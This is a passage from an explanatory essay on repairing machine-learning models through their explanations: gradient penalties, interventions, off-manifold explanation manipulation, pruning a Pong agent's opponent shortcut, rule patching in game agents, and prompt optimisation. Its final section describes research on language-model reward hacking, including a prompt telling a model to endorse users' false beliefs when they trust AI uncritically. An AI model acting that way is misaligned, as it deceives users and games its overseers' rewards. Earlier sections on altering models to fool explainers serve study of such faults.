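*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder version of this in a network trained with a gradient penalty. The data were points on a plane, and only the horizontal coordinate was supposed to matter. After training, the boundary between the classes was almost vertical near every training point, so the vertical gradient there was close to zero. Between those points the boundary curved, so moving a point up or down could still change its class. A stronger penalty on the size of the weights straightened the boundary because it smooths the whole function, but this can reduce accuracy if the task needs a function with sharp bends.

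A network can also keep using a feature in layers that the explainer does not cover. Ferreira and colleagues trained the top layer's attention in their review classifiers to match the words people had marked, then scored each layer on that match. It improved only in the top layer. They conclude that the classifiers kept using other words in the lower layers.

A feature can leave the explanation and still affect the decision, but this does not always happen. The grey squares in Decoy MNIST had only ten shades in training, so a network could have learned a function that was flat around each shade but differed between shades, and still used the shade to identify the digit. The high test accuracy of the penalised networks shows that they did not learn such a function.

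### Changing the feature directly

In an intervention, we change one feature, keep everything else the same and compare the model's outputs. In the flat example, switching x changes p by 0.9. Because x has only two values, one switch per example shows whether the model depends on x for that example.

A continuous feature needs more trials, and Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, calculate how many. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, and a tester wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. A test with n random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects the dependence with a probability of at least

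1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance of detection. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so for ten features the tester needs about 20,000 trials for a chance above 90%.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that two popular explainers cannot reliably replace such trials. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input. SHAP measures how much the output changes on average when a feature joins different sets of other features, with missing features filled in from other data. For a class of explainers that includes both, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the example. A feature with an attribution of zero may therefore have a strong effect, and in the worst case a user who relies on these scores does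 no better than guessing. In the flat example, for instance, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of about 0.9 when x is 1 but 0 when x is 0, although switching x would matter just as much in both cases.

In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients and LIME did better on some tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. These networks had no explanation term in their loss, so single-pixel attributions were poor evidence even before any repair.

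Attribution to a feature can also stay high after the model comes to rely on it less. *HullProbe* (2026) studied ship classifiers trained on images in which hull colour correlated with the class. Across five methods for removing this shortcut, the share of attribution on the hull varied by at most 0.05, whether the explainer was GradCAM, Integrated Gradients or one that masks random parts of the image, while the effect of flipping the hull's colour varied by 0.27. The attribution maps located the shortcut but were a poor guide to how much each network depended on it.

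An intervention can show how much of a fault remains. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) tested an image classifier that had learned to respond to a small patch. Adding the patch changed the classifier's prediction on 33.5% of 9,000 test images. Training on counterexamples reduced this to about 10.1%, and accuracy on pictures of cars, the class affected by the fault, rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. The repair was still incomplete, since the patch changed only 1.2% of predictions in a comparable network without the fault.

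Heo and colleagues also use interventions in training, varying the irrelevant features of each example and penalising errors on the altered copies. This makes the network less sensitive to both tiny and larger changes in those features. The method becomes less effective when there are many irrelevant features. Suppose D irrelevant features each equal the label exactly, and one relevant feature equals the label plus random noise of variance 1/K. A linear model trained on randomly altered copies gives the relevant feature a weight of K / (K + D). With K = 10, this weight is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but only 0.10 for 90. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining altered copies with a gradient penalty. A developer who trains this way needs a different kind of alteration for the held-out check, since the network has already been trained on the first kind.

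### Gradients that the data do not determine

The flat example works because there are no data between 0 and 1 to constrain the function. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, argue that most real data leave functions similarly unconstrained. An image may have thousands of pixels, but realistic images vary in far fewer independent ways. They lie on a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values.

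Training on realistic images determines what the network does on this surface, and therefore the part of the gradient that runs along it, but not the part that points away from it. Since far more directions lead off the surface than along it, most of a gradient explanation depends on how the network would respond to inputs that never occur. Integrated Gradients has a related problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a path starting from an all-zero baseline can run outside the data, where training does not constrain the gradients.

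Anders and colleagues state this freedom as a theorem. Let the surface have d dimensions and each input have D features. For any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier that gives identical outputs on the surface but has a gradient close to the target. After rescaling, the mean squared difference between the gradient and the target is at most d/D. If 784-pixel images varied in only 20 independent ways, for instance, this difference would be less than 0.03.

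In one example, a bank scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. Every applicant pays 40% of their income in tax, so 400 × income − 1,000 × tax is always zero. A second classifier can add this quantity to the score without changing the result for any applicant. But its gradients are 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so gender appears negligible although it matters as much as before.

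This matters for repairs even when nobody intends to deceive. Penalizing gradients at the training points can change the part of the gradient that points away from the surface the data lie on without reducing accuracy, because the labels do not constrain that part. Changing how the network behaves on real data may reduce accuracy, especially if the shortcut predicts the labels well.

Anders and colleagues propose projecting each explanation onto the surface, which removes the part the data do not determine. In the bank example, income and tax always rise and fall together. Projection gives both classifiers the same explanation, about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax. The projected explanations of image classifiers were also much harder to manipulate, even by training directly against them.

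The method requires an estimate of the surface around every input. For simple images, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat plane through each image's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they needed another neural network and about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe larger photographs as difficult and computationally demanding. Projection also would not reveal the fault in the flat example, because the data contain no gradual change from x = 0 to x = 1 for it to follow, and the gradient is zero at both points.

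### A true explanation and an unchanged disparity

Retraining can hide a model's reliance on a feature from several standard explainers, as Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) note in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*. In their own experiment, however, the feature actually stopped affecting the model, but the problem it had caused remained.

Their model predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They retrained it to suppress the influence of sex. Afterwards, changing only a person's recorded sex would not change the output, so an attribution of zero for sex was correct. But more than 98% of the predictions on test data were the same as before, and the demographic parity gap, the difference between the average predictions for men and women, fell only from 0.193 to 0.184.

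The disparity persisted through features correlated with sex. Begley and colleagues divided it among the features with a version of the method behind SHAP. The share for sex fell to zero, while the shares for marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household, such as husband or wife) rose. This is a displaced fault, and intervening on sex alone would not reveal it. Because the shares must add up to the whole disparity, lowering one cannot hide the total.

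The repair succeeded if the aim was to treat two people the same when their records differ only in sex, but it barely helped if the aim was similar average predictions for men and women. Making the averages similar may even require the model to use sex. When Begley and colleagues trained another model to reduce the gap in average predictions directly, the contributions of sex and relationship almost exactly cancelled those of marital status and the other features. A zero attribution for sex was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a small gap.

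### Checking an explanation against real data

Interventions have a weakness too, because they can create inputs that never occur. In the second bank classifier, changing tax without changing income would move the score enormously, but no applicant has such a record. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that a test of explanations should use only real data. Their method, AXE, tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output. For each example, AXE finds the real examples that are most similar on those features alone, then uses the model's outputs for these neighbors to predict its output for the original example. The explanation's score is the share of correct predictions.

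Suppose the data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs 1 whenever the first coordinate is positive. If an explanation of the output at (2, 2) names the first coordinate, AXE tests it by looking up examples whose first coordinate is near 2. The model outputs 1 for all of them, so the explanation scores about 1. If the explanation names the second coordinate, AXE looks up examples whose second coordinate is near 2. The model outputs 0 for about half of these, so the score is about 0.5. A test that slightly changes the named coordinate cannot distinguish the two explanations, because neither change crosses the model's decision boundary. Larger changes can distinguish them, but are more likely to produce unrealistic points.

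In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply the check to models that make nearly the same predictions. The models based their decisions on race or gender, but had been altered using other researchers' methods so that LIME or SHAP would name a harmless feature instead. AXE scored the correct explanation above the false ones in all ten comparisons. Of two tests that disturb the inputs, one failed in three comparisons and the other in seven. Rawal and colleagues attribute these failures to the tests' close resemblance to LIME and SHAP, which means that a model altered to mislead the explainer can also mislead the test.

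AXE measures whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. In the retrained income model, sex would probably still help predict the output because it correlates with marital status. On the delivery robot's training doors, an explanation that named the paint and one that named the room number would both score perfectly, so AXE could not identify which feature the robot uses.

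## Removing the opponent from a Pong agent's inputs

Deleting a feature from a model's inputs is a stricter repair than penalising the feature in the loss, because the model cannot respond to a feature it never receives. One example comes from Pong, an Atari game of table tennis in which two paddles move up and down at opposite edges of the screen. The first player to reach 21 points wins. An agent's score is its own points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

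### How the shortcut came to light

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents to play Pong against the game's built-in opponent. An ordinary agent, a convolutional network that took screen images as input, scored 16.4 on average. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's decision, marked the ball and both paddles. The agent therefore seemed to be playing soundly, because a player has to watch the ball to return it and watch the opponent to hit the ball past it.

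The fault was found in another kind of agent, whose decisions people can read as rules. In one position, the rule behind the agent's move compared the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's, so the agent seemed to be ignoring the ball, at least to some degree. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game's program makes the opponent follow the ball with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. Squaring this gives 0.992, so the opponent's height accounts for about 99% of the variance in the ball's height. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

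To test whether the agents depended on the opponent, Delfosse and colleagues made it invisible but left it playing. Agents of both kinds fell to the level of random play, which scores −20.7 on normal Pong. They conclude that the result casts doubt on whether importance maps are faithful and, more importantly, on whether they are detailed enough. The second criticism seems better founded. The maps marked the opponent, which the agents did depend on, but could not show that the agents were using it to work out where the ball was.

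Hiding the opponent is a crude test, however, because the agents had learned to play with an opponent in view, and some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar screen. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) keeps the opponent visible but changes how it moves. While the ball travels towards the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's position in the game's memory to where it last hit the ball. The opponent therefore stands still when the agent could otherwise follow it, and moves normally again after the agent returns the ball.

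Agents trained on normal Pong with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) scored 16.0 on the normal game and −12.6 with this "lazy" opponent. The altered game is no harder to win, since agents trained on it scored 18.1. Human players lost heavily in both versions, scoring −13.7 on the normal game and −12.2 on the altered one.

A score of −12.6 is still well above random play, which scored −20.1 against the lazy opponent. The agents may have kept some ability to track the ball, or the motionless paddle may have given them a rough idea of where the ball had come from. Either way, the test confirms that the agents depend heavily on the opponent's movement, and it does so without removing the opponent from the screen.

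### From the screen to a decision tree

The agents with readable rules are Successive Concept Bottleneck agents, or SCoBots. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that translates the input into concepts people understand, such as the position of a ball, and passes only these on to the rest of the model. SCoBots have two such stages before the choice of action:

screen → objects → relations → action

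The object extractor turns the screen into a list of objects and their properties, including type, size, colour, and current and previous position. For these experiments, Delfosse and colleagues took the list from OCAtari, a tool that reads the objects' properties from the game's memory, instead of training an extractor.

Next, hand-written functions compute relational concepts from the list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the velocity of one. These functions are fixed, so training cannot change what "distance" means. The action selector, a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, uses the resulting numbers to pick an action. Reinforcement learning trains only this network.

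A network of that size is still hard to read, so Delfosse and colleagues distil it into a decision tree with VIPER, the name of Bastani and colleagues' method. VIPER weights each recorded state by how much a wrong action could cost there:

weight = expected return under the network's policy − expected return after the worst action

The weight is small when the ball is flying away from the agent, because even a bad move leaves time to recover, and large when the ball is about to arrive, because a bad move can then lose the point. The tree therefore imitates the network most closely when a point is at stake, even if it has too few branches to match the network everywhere.

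Each question in the tree compares one concept with a number, and the questions that lead to an action serve as its explanation. In a skiing game, a SCoBot steered right because its horizontal distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels. Reading the tree for Pong in the same way showed that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle.

### Pruning the opponent

An expert can prune a SCoBot's inputs by removing a whole object, a property such as colour, a function such as distance, or the use of a function on one pair of objects. For Pong, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, so neither its position nor any relation involving it could reach the action selector. They also removed colours and several relations they considered unimportant.

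They trained each kind of agent for 20 million frames, in three runs with different random seeds. From each run they took the version that scored best during training and tested it on 20 games. The table gives the average scores. "Guided" means people pruned the inputs and, in Kangaroo, also changed the reward.

| Player | Pong | Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|
| Image network | 16.4 | 790 |
| SCoBot without guidance | 17.2 | 2,777 |
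| Guided SCoBot | 17.5 | 4,050 |
| Human | 14.6 | 3,035 |
| Random | −20.7 | 52 |

On normal Pong, pruning made no clear difference to the score, and it cut the training time from 7 hours 41 minutes to 5 hours 42 minutes. The built-in opponent easily catches flat shots but tends to miss the steep ones that come off the edge of a paddle. An agent can play those steep shots without knowing where the opponent is, so it can still score even though it cannot aim away from the opponent.

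Delfosse and colleagues report that the pruned agent could also play with the opponent hidden. This was predictable, because the pruned agent never receives the opponent's position and the hidden opponent plays as it did before. The pruned agent's score of 17.5 on normal Pong was less predictable. It shows that the ball and the agent's own paddle provide enough information to win, which the researchers could not have known from the faulty agent.

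### What the guarantee covers

The statement "This agent does not use the opponent" is now true by construction. If we move the opponent and leave every other object where it is, the action selector receives the same numbers and picks the same action. This holds for movements of any size, whereas a gradient of zero only rules out an effect from very small ones. Further training cannot undo it as long as the set of inputs stays the same.

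The agent and the opponent both follow the ball, so their moves will still correlate, and AXE could give the opponent's height a good score. Reading the list of inputs is a better check in this case.

The guarantee also depends on removing the whole object. Delfosse and colleagues describe a narrower option, which is to stop the vertical distance function from being applied to the two paddles. But SCoBots can pass the positions of objects to the action selector alongside the relations. If the opponent's position is still among them, one unit of a neural network can recompute part of the missing relation:

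unit = max(0, opponent's height − agent's height)

Another unit, with the two heights swapped, covers the cases where the agent's paddle is higher. Training would favour this because the opponent's height still predicts the ball's.

A decision tree cannot recover the distance so easily, because each of its tests compares a single number with a constant. The paddles can move over about 156 pixels. A tree could divide this range into 16 bands to tell which paddle is higher, except when they are within five pixels of each other. It would need 15 tests to separate the bands and another test of the opponent's height in each band, or 31 tests in place of one. A large enough tree could still do this, so pruning the relation only makes the distance harder to recover. However, anyone reading the tree would see the opponent's height in many of its tests.

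Errors in the object extractor can weaken the guarantee too. In these experiments, the ball's position came from the game's memory, so the value labelled "ball" was the ball's actual position. An extractor that works from images has to learn to find the ball, and in its training images the ball is nearly always level with the opponent's paddle. When the ball flickers, the extractor could place it at the opponent's height and be nearly correct. The opponent would then affect the agent's decisions through the value labelled "ball", while the tree would mention only the ball. For such an agent, hiding the opponent or making it stand still would test whether the repair had removed the opponent's influence.

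SCoBots reduce this risk by training the extractor separately from the action selector. The game's reward therefore doesn't train the extractor to encode useful information about the opponent in its output, although the extractor's own training data might still do so.

Pruning one object doesn't show whether the agent uses the others correctly. In Pong, the agent has few other objects on which to form a new shortcut, and if it wins without seeing the opponent, it must be getting its information from the ball. It could still depend on, for example, the ball's usual speed or bounce. Games with more objects allow more new shortcuts, and the expert has to recognise each one.

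The explanation's accuracy also depends on whether developers deploy the tree or the network. Neither can use the opponent's position once it is removed from the inputs, but the rest of the explanation describes the tree exactly and the network only approximately. Suppose the tree moves the paddle up whenever the ball is more than ten pixels above it. The network may do the same in nearly all the states that VIPER recorded but act differently in a state that none of the trees reached. A developer who deploys the network because it plays better, but uses the tree to explain it, is describing a slightly different agent. The developer also has to distil a new tree after each retraining, or the explanation will be out of date.

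### Adding a reward in Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey captive. But punching monkeys earns more points in total than rescuing the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. The fault here lies in the reward, which pays for something other than the purpose of the game. Deleting an input would not correct that, so Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the joey:

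added reward = pixels moved in the correct direction + (pixels climbed ÷ 5)

The correct direction is left on even-numbered floors and right on odd-numbered ones, with the top floor numbered zero. Moving the wrong way or falling gives a negative reward.

Guided SCoBots completed the level much more often than unguided ones, which completed it more often than image networks. The average score also rose, from 2,777 to 4,050, but the score is a poor measure of this repair because it includes points for punching monkeys, so an agent can score well without ever reaching the joey.

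The reward formula uses only the floor and the agent's own movement, not the joey's position. An agent could therefore collect all of this reward by learning which way to walk on each floor, so the new behaviour does not show whether it climbs in order to find the joey.

The platform game *CoinRun* shows why the distinction matters. During training, the coin that the agent was supposed to reach was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, they discovered that the agents had learned to run to the end of the level, as Delfosse and colleagues recount in *HackAtari*. A similar test in Kangaroo would be to move the joey to another floor.

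An added reward can also produce a new fault. In the skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded agents for approaching the flags that a skier is supposed to pass between. The agent learned to stop and stay between two flags. They then added a reward for speed, and the average score improved to −6,530, compared with −23,004 for agents without guidance and −4,336 for people.

Delfosse and colleagues also tried a reward in Pong, which allows a direct comparison with pruning. A random agent wins a point only about once every 2,230 steps, so training starts slowly. Rewarding the agent for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height reduced this to about 820 steps. They observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either.

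That observation is useful, but it gives less assurance than removing the opponent does. The ball and the opponent are at such similar heights that an agent could earn most of the extra reward by following the opponent, and only slightly more by following the ball. The agent also still sees the opponent, so it could still learn the shortcut. A developer would therefore have to repeat the tests after any further training, but with the pruned agent would only have to check that its inputs have not changed.

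### Simplified games and causal models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) later examined how common such shortcuts are by testing agents on simplified versions of the games they had learned. With the lazy opponent in Pong, the scores of PPO agents fell from 18 to −15, while those of agents trained with IMPALA, another reinforcement learning method, fell only from 9 to 6. The IMPALA agents were weaker at the normal game but depended much less on the opponent's movement, so the shortcut is not inevitable even for agents that receive the opponent among their inputs.

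SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of the agents tested, at 20%. This is some evidence that agents built on objects and relations cope better with changes to a game. It is only indirect evidence for pruning, because an average over many games does not isolate the effect of removing one object from one game.

Kangaroo also has a simplified version without monkeys or falling coconuts. In *HackAtari*, human players raised their average score from 2,344 to 12,200 in this version, since they could climb safely to the joey, but PPO agents trained on the normal game fell from 1,838 to 0. The simplified version would be a good held-out check for a repaired Kangaroo agent, because an agent that had learned to climb should find it easier. However, agents trained directly on the simplified version also scored 0, probably because they never reached the joey by chance and so never received a reward.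 A score of 0 alone therefore does not prove that an agent learned to fight instead of climb.

These tests reveal a shortcut only after someone thinks of a suitable change to the game. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) aim to find the relevant causes automatically. They note that describing the screen as a list of objects does not separate the ball's role from the opponent's, because the two still move together. The unpruned SCoBots, for example, had the ball's exact position but still followed the opponent.

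Their program, COMET, is meant to recover the rules that a game runs on. It records the screen, the game's memory and the player's actions, then searches for short formulas that link them. It might find, for example, that the ball's height on the screen equals the number in one memory cell minus 14. It then searches for a formula that predicts how this number changes, such as adding the number in a second cell at every step. A language model then uses the formulas to label the second cell as the ball's vertical speed.

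Dillies and colleagues ran COMET, a program designed to find causes, on about 8,000 steps of Pong played by a person. It correctly identified the cells for the ball's horizontal and vertical speed, but wrongly inferred that the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed. The opponent moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. The search selected the wrong formula because it is simpler and fits nearly all the recorded steps, the same correlation that had misled the agents.

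More recordings of ordinary play would not necessarily correct this. Dillies and colleagues propose changing the ball's speed in the game's memory and checking whether the opponent's movement changes directly with it, or asking a language model to choose the more sensible rule. They had already made such changes by hand to check COMET's results, but had not yet built them into the program or trained an agent on the rules it found. Until a program can do this reliably, someone who wants to prune an agent's inputs has to know which objects ought to matter.

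## Patching game agents with rules taken from their explanations

People can also correct an explanation directly and make the corrected version part of the policy. The explanation is then an instruction as well as a description, and it's true of the repaired agent only if the agent follows it.

### Editing a Super Mario bot's explanation

In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) let people repair a bot that plays a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* by editing sentences about its decisions. The bot represents each state with 17 features, such as what fills the nine squares around Mario, whether a cliff is near and how far away the nearest enemy is. It has estimated from experience where each action is likely to lead and the value of each state, which is the expected return from that state.

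A user can pause the game and ask why the bot acted as it did. The answer has four parts:

- Two features that serve as the reason for the action. The system collects the states whose value is within 5% of the current state's and picks the features that occur most often among them.
- The risk. The system puts the probability of reaching a bad state into words and calls the action safe or dangerous.
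- The bot's short-term goal. The system simulates the next two seconds and picks the source of reward that contributed most, such as killing an enemy.
- A comparison with another action, which is either one the user asks about or the bot's second-best option. If the user asks why the bot did not take an action, the system also looks for a feature value that would have made the bot take it.

The user corrects this explanation through drop-down menus, choosing which features should matter, which action the bot should take and which goal it should pursue. The system then builds a small training environment from situations that match those features and rewards the bot only for reaching the user's goal. The bot first takes the action the user chose for a set number of steps. After that, it acts randomly with probability 0.2 and otherwise follows its old policy. The probability of acting randomly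 rises by 0.05 with each failure. Training normally ends when the bot has reached the goal three times, and the system calculates a new policy and new values from the recorded moves. The whole process takes 5 to 30 seconds.

The system then overwrites the old policy in every state that has the selected feature values. The 17 features allow about 62 million combinations. About 1.3 million of these share any given horizontal and vertical distance to the nearest enemy, although many never occur in play. A correction can therefore affect situations the user never considered, such as one with a cliff nearby. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that patches with contradictory goals for similar states can cause unwanted behaviour, and suggest letting users limit a patch to one place.

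Thirteen people who were not experts in reinforcement learning tried the system on a level designed to make the bot fail in three places. The bot ran into enemies when there were coins above it, hit a platform when it tried to jump on an enemy, and jumped in circles near an enemy trapped beside a pipe. Fixing these faults took about 25 minutes on average. Twelve people ended up with a bot that completed the level, and eight made every change they wanted.

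For comparison, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi trained eight new bots with adjusted rewards, which took between 3 and 7 hours. Two of these bots still had all three faults, and the other six still ran into enemies under coins. Patching was clearly faster, but users judged the patches on the level they had just patched, not on held-out levels. The study also didn't measure whether the patched bot's explanations were accurate.

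### What the patched bot's next explanation would contain

The edited sentence may not describe the patched bot. The user's action only guides exploration, so the new policy can use a different action if that one reaches the goal more reliably. The edited text can also keep parts of the old explanation. In Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's example for the trapped enemy, the user's correction still describes running left, the old action, as safe, although the plan is now a fast jump to the right. Their correction for the platform fault has the same problem. These errors do not affect the patch, because the training algorithm uses only the features, action and goal. But anyone who kept the text as a record of the repair would have a safety statement about the wrong action.

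Asking the bot for a new explanation may not solve this, because the patch replaces the policy but only slightly adjusts the values:

new value = old value + 0.1 × patch's value

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi did not test how this affects later explanations, so the following is inferred from their formulas. Suppose a state has a value of −40 because the old policy usually led to death from there. A patch that assigns the state 60 makes the bot survive but raises the state's value only to −34, and it would take seven such patches to make the value positive. To explain the bot's new action, the system collects states with values between −35.7 and −32.3. Many of these are probably states where the bot still usually dies, so the explanation could justify a successful move by citing features typical of states that lead to death.

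A reason to adjust the values cautiously is that the patch's values count only the user's goal. They are therefore on a different scale from the old ones, and copying them over could distort comparisons between states. The drawback of caution is that the agent's stated reasons lag behind its behaviour.

The short-term goal should be more up to date, since it comes from simulating the patched policy. The safety statement may not be, because it depends on the bot's estimates of where actions lead. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe merging the patch's policy and values into the bot, but not its new estimates. They suspect that a wrong estimate made the bot run into enemies under coins. If that estimate remains, the patched bot could avoid the enemies while its explanation still contained the error. Rerunning an explainer normally fixes an outdated explanation, but in this case the explainer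 would still use the old estimate.

### Extending a PAC-Man agent's rules

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a system that extracts rules from an agent's behaviour, extends them to related situations and enforces those that raise the reward. It leaves the agent's Q-network unchanged. This network estimates the return from each action, and the agent normally chooses the action with the highest estimate.

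To extract rules, LEGIBLE lets the agent play 600 episodes and records every state and action. It uses LIME to score how much each feature mattered in a sample of these decisions. A rule-learning algorithm called RIPPER then builds rules one condition at a time, favouring features with high LIME scores. Positive rules describe when the agent takes an action, and negative rules describe when it avoids one, meaning the action has the lowest estimate. LEGIBLE discards any rule that is less than 90% accurate or applies in less than 1% of cases.

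In PAC-Man, where the agent eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase it, one of these rules was

avoid north ← there is a wall to the north

When the agent walks into a wall, it stays where it is and loses a point. This is true in every direction, but the network may not have learned that. A person therefore tells LEGIBLE that rotating the maze by 90 degrees turns north into east, east into south and so on, and LEGIBLE uses this to turn a rule for one direction into rules for the other three.

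On one of the largest levels, Tappler and colleagues found an agent that avoided going north when a wall was in the way and there was no food in that direction. The rule they extracted for south had four extra conditions, including that the nearest food was to the east. Enforcing the simpler rule in all four directions raised the reward.

Rotating a rule turns it from a description of the network into a proposal for changing its behaviour. If enforcing the rotated rules raises the reward, the network can't have fully followed them before, because enforcing rules it already followed would change nothing.

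LEGIBLE tests each rule together with its generalised copies, over 250 episodes in PAC-Man or 100 in a set of driving tasks. It then combines the sets that significantly raised the reward, leaving out any that do not raise the average further. Tappler and colleagues compared the result with the original agents and with agents trained for twice as long. These are the average rewards:

| Environment | Original agent | Longer training | Enforced rules | Gain from rules |
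|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Man, small | 1,023.6 | 1,018.4 | 1,268.9 | 24% |
| Small, no capsules | 450.6 | 447.9 | 635.7 | 41% |
| PAC-Man, medium | 1,339.6 | 1,371.4 | 1,601.1 | 20% |
| Medium, no capsules | 840.9 | 789.4 | 1,050.2 | 25% |
| PAC-Man, original size | 1,590.5 | 1,552.4 | 2,013.6 | 27% |
| Original size, no capsules | 784.8 | 796.4 | 1,194.8 | 52% |
| Highway | 41.7 | 68.9 | 110.4 | 165% |
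| Highway-fast | 48.1 | 74.3 | 193.8 | 303% |
| Merge | 23.8 | 25.6 | 28.7 | 21% |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 10% |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 499.0 | 777.2 | 115% |

The rules raised the average reward in all eleven environments, and by more than longer training did. The largest gain was in highway-fast. Tappler and colleagues report it as about 273%, but their averages imply 303%. The higher figure matches the fourfold rise that *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning* (Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci, 2026) reports for the highway environment. Luck could not plausibly produce a fourfold rise, but it may account for some of the smaller gains, since LEGIBLE tried between about 20 and 120 rule sets per agent and kept the best. The difference at the intersection, for example, is not much larger than the standard errors.

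It is less clear that the extracted rules caused that rise. As a control, Tappler and colleagues enforced random rules that resembled the extracted ones in length, feature values and the mix of positive and negative rules. In highway-fast, 20% of the random sets significantly raised the reward, compared with 12% of the extracted sets. Random rules also did better in highway and merge. The driving agents may have been weak enough that many kinds of interference helped, much as CDEP improved a classifier even with arbitrary masks. In PAC-Man, extracted rules raised the reward in 8% to 16% of tests and random rules in at most 4%, which is better evidence that the content of the rules mattered.

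A rule can also explain a fault without helping to repair it. Tappler and colleagues noticed that agents trained with PPO chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into dangerous ones. The extracted rules suggested a reason, since on the small level only 21% of the rules for PPO agents included whether a ghost was vulnerable, compared with 60% for the Q-network agents. But the researchers found that enforcing rules does not work well for PPO.

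### When an enforced rule is true

A separate program checks each enforced rule at every step and can override the network, so the rule correctly describes the combined system of network and rules. But this guarantee depends on how the program handles conflicts between rules. If all the positive rules that apply prescribe the same action, LEGIBLE takes that action and ignores the negative rules. Otherwise, it blocks the actions that negative rules forbid and takes the remaining action with the highest estimate. If every action is blocked, it chooses at random.

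Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give two example rules that could conflict. One is to go south if there is food to the south, and the other is to avoid going south if a ghost is close in that direction. If LEGIBLE enforced only these two rules and both applied, the agent would walk towards the ghost. The ghost rule would then be a false description of the combined system in exactly the situation it was meant for. LEGIBLE's tests would probably reject this pair, since the agent loses 500 points when it collides with a dangerous ghost, but conflicts that lose fewer points could pass. An accurate explanation of the combined system therefore has to include the order of priority as well as the rules.

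Rules that only describe the network can also become misleading because the combined system visits different states, even though the network itself hasn't changed. In highway-fast, for example, the higher reward may mean that the car survives longer and reaches traffic that the original agent rarely encountered. LEGIBLE measured the accuracy of its rules in states that the unguided agent visited.

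Suppose a rule was 95% accurate in those states. With enforcement on, 40% of the states where it applies are new, and it is only 60% accurate there. Its overall accuracy is then

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%

LEGIBLE would have discarded a rule with this accuracy. A developer can fix the problem by recording new episodes with enforcement on and extracting the rules again. The new rules will describe the network if the developer records the action the network ranked highest, or the combined system if the developer records the action the system took.

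The same research group has also worked on building rules into the network. Lopez-Miguel describes OFTEN-DeepRL, a method that does this using reinforcement learning from demonstrations. This removes the need for a separate program to enforce the rules, but the network is no longer guaranteed to follow them. It could follow a rule in the demonstrated situations and break it in others, so the rule would again need testing like any other explanation.

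### Editing the prompt of a language model

A language model can receive its rules in plain English. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (updated June 2026), Biddulph and Carroll leave a model's weights unchanged and search for a system prompt (instructions given to the model before its task) that earns a high reward. Their search method, GEPA, has the model attempt many tasks and scores its responses with a reward function. A second language model then reads the responses and scores and proposes a better prompt. GEPA repeats this and keeps the prompts that perform best.

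Biddulph and Carroll deliberately used reward functions that a model could exploit, a behaviour known as reward hacking. In one setting, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint suggesting a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following it. In another, the model built chains of words and criticised its own work, but a grader was more likely to reject the work if the model admitted flaws. In the third, simulated users held false beliefs, and the model earned reward for agreeing with users who had trusted AI uncritically in the past and for correcting sceptical ones.

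In the third setting, the optimised prompt described the whole strategy: it instructed the model to check the user's history, debunk the belief if the user usually verified advice, and endorse it if the user followed advice without question. This distinction very rarely appeared in the chains of thought of models trained with reinforcement learning. Across all three settings, most prompts that caused frequent hacking described the hacking, and they did so more consistently than the chains of thought of models that hacked at similar rates.

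Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the exploitative instructions and keep the rest. In general, the reward that GEPA had optimised fell, performance on the intended task rose and the model hacked less often. The improvement on the intended task is the most useful result, because GEPA had not optimised for it. The fall in hacking shows that the deleted instructions had helped cause the behaviour they described.

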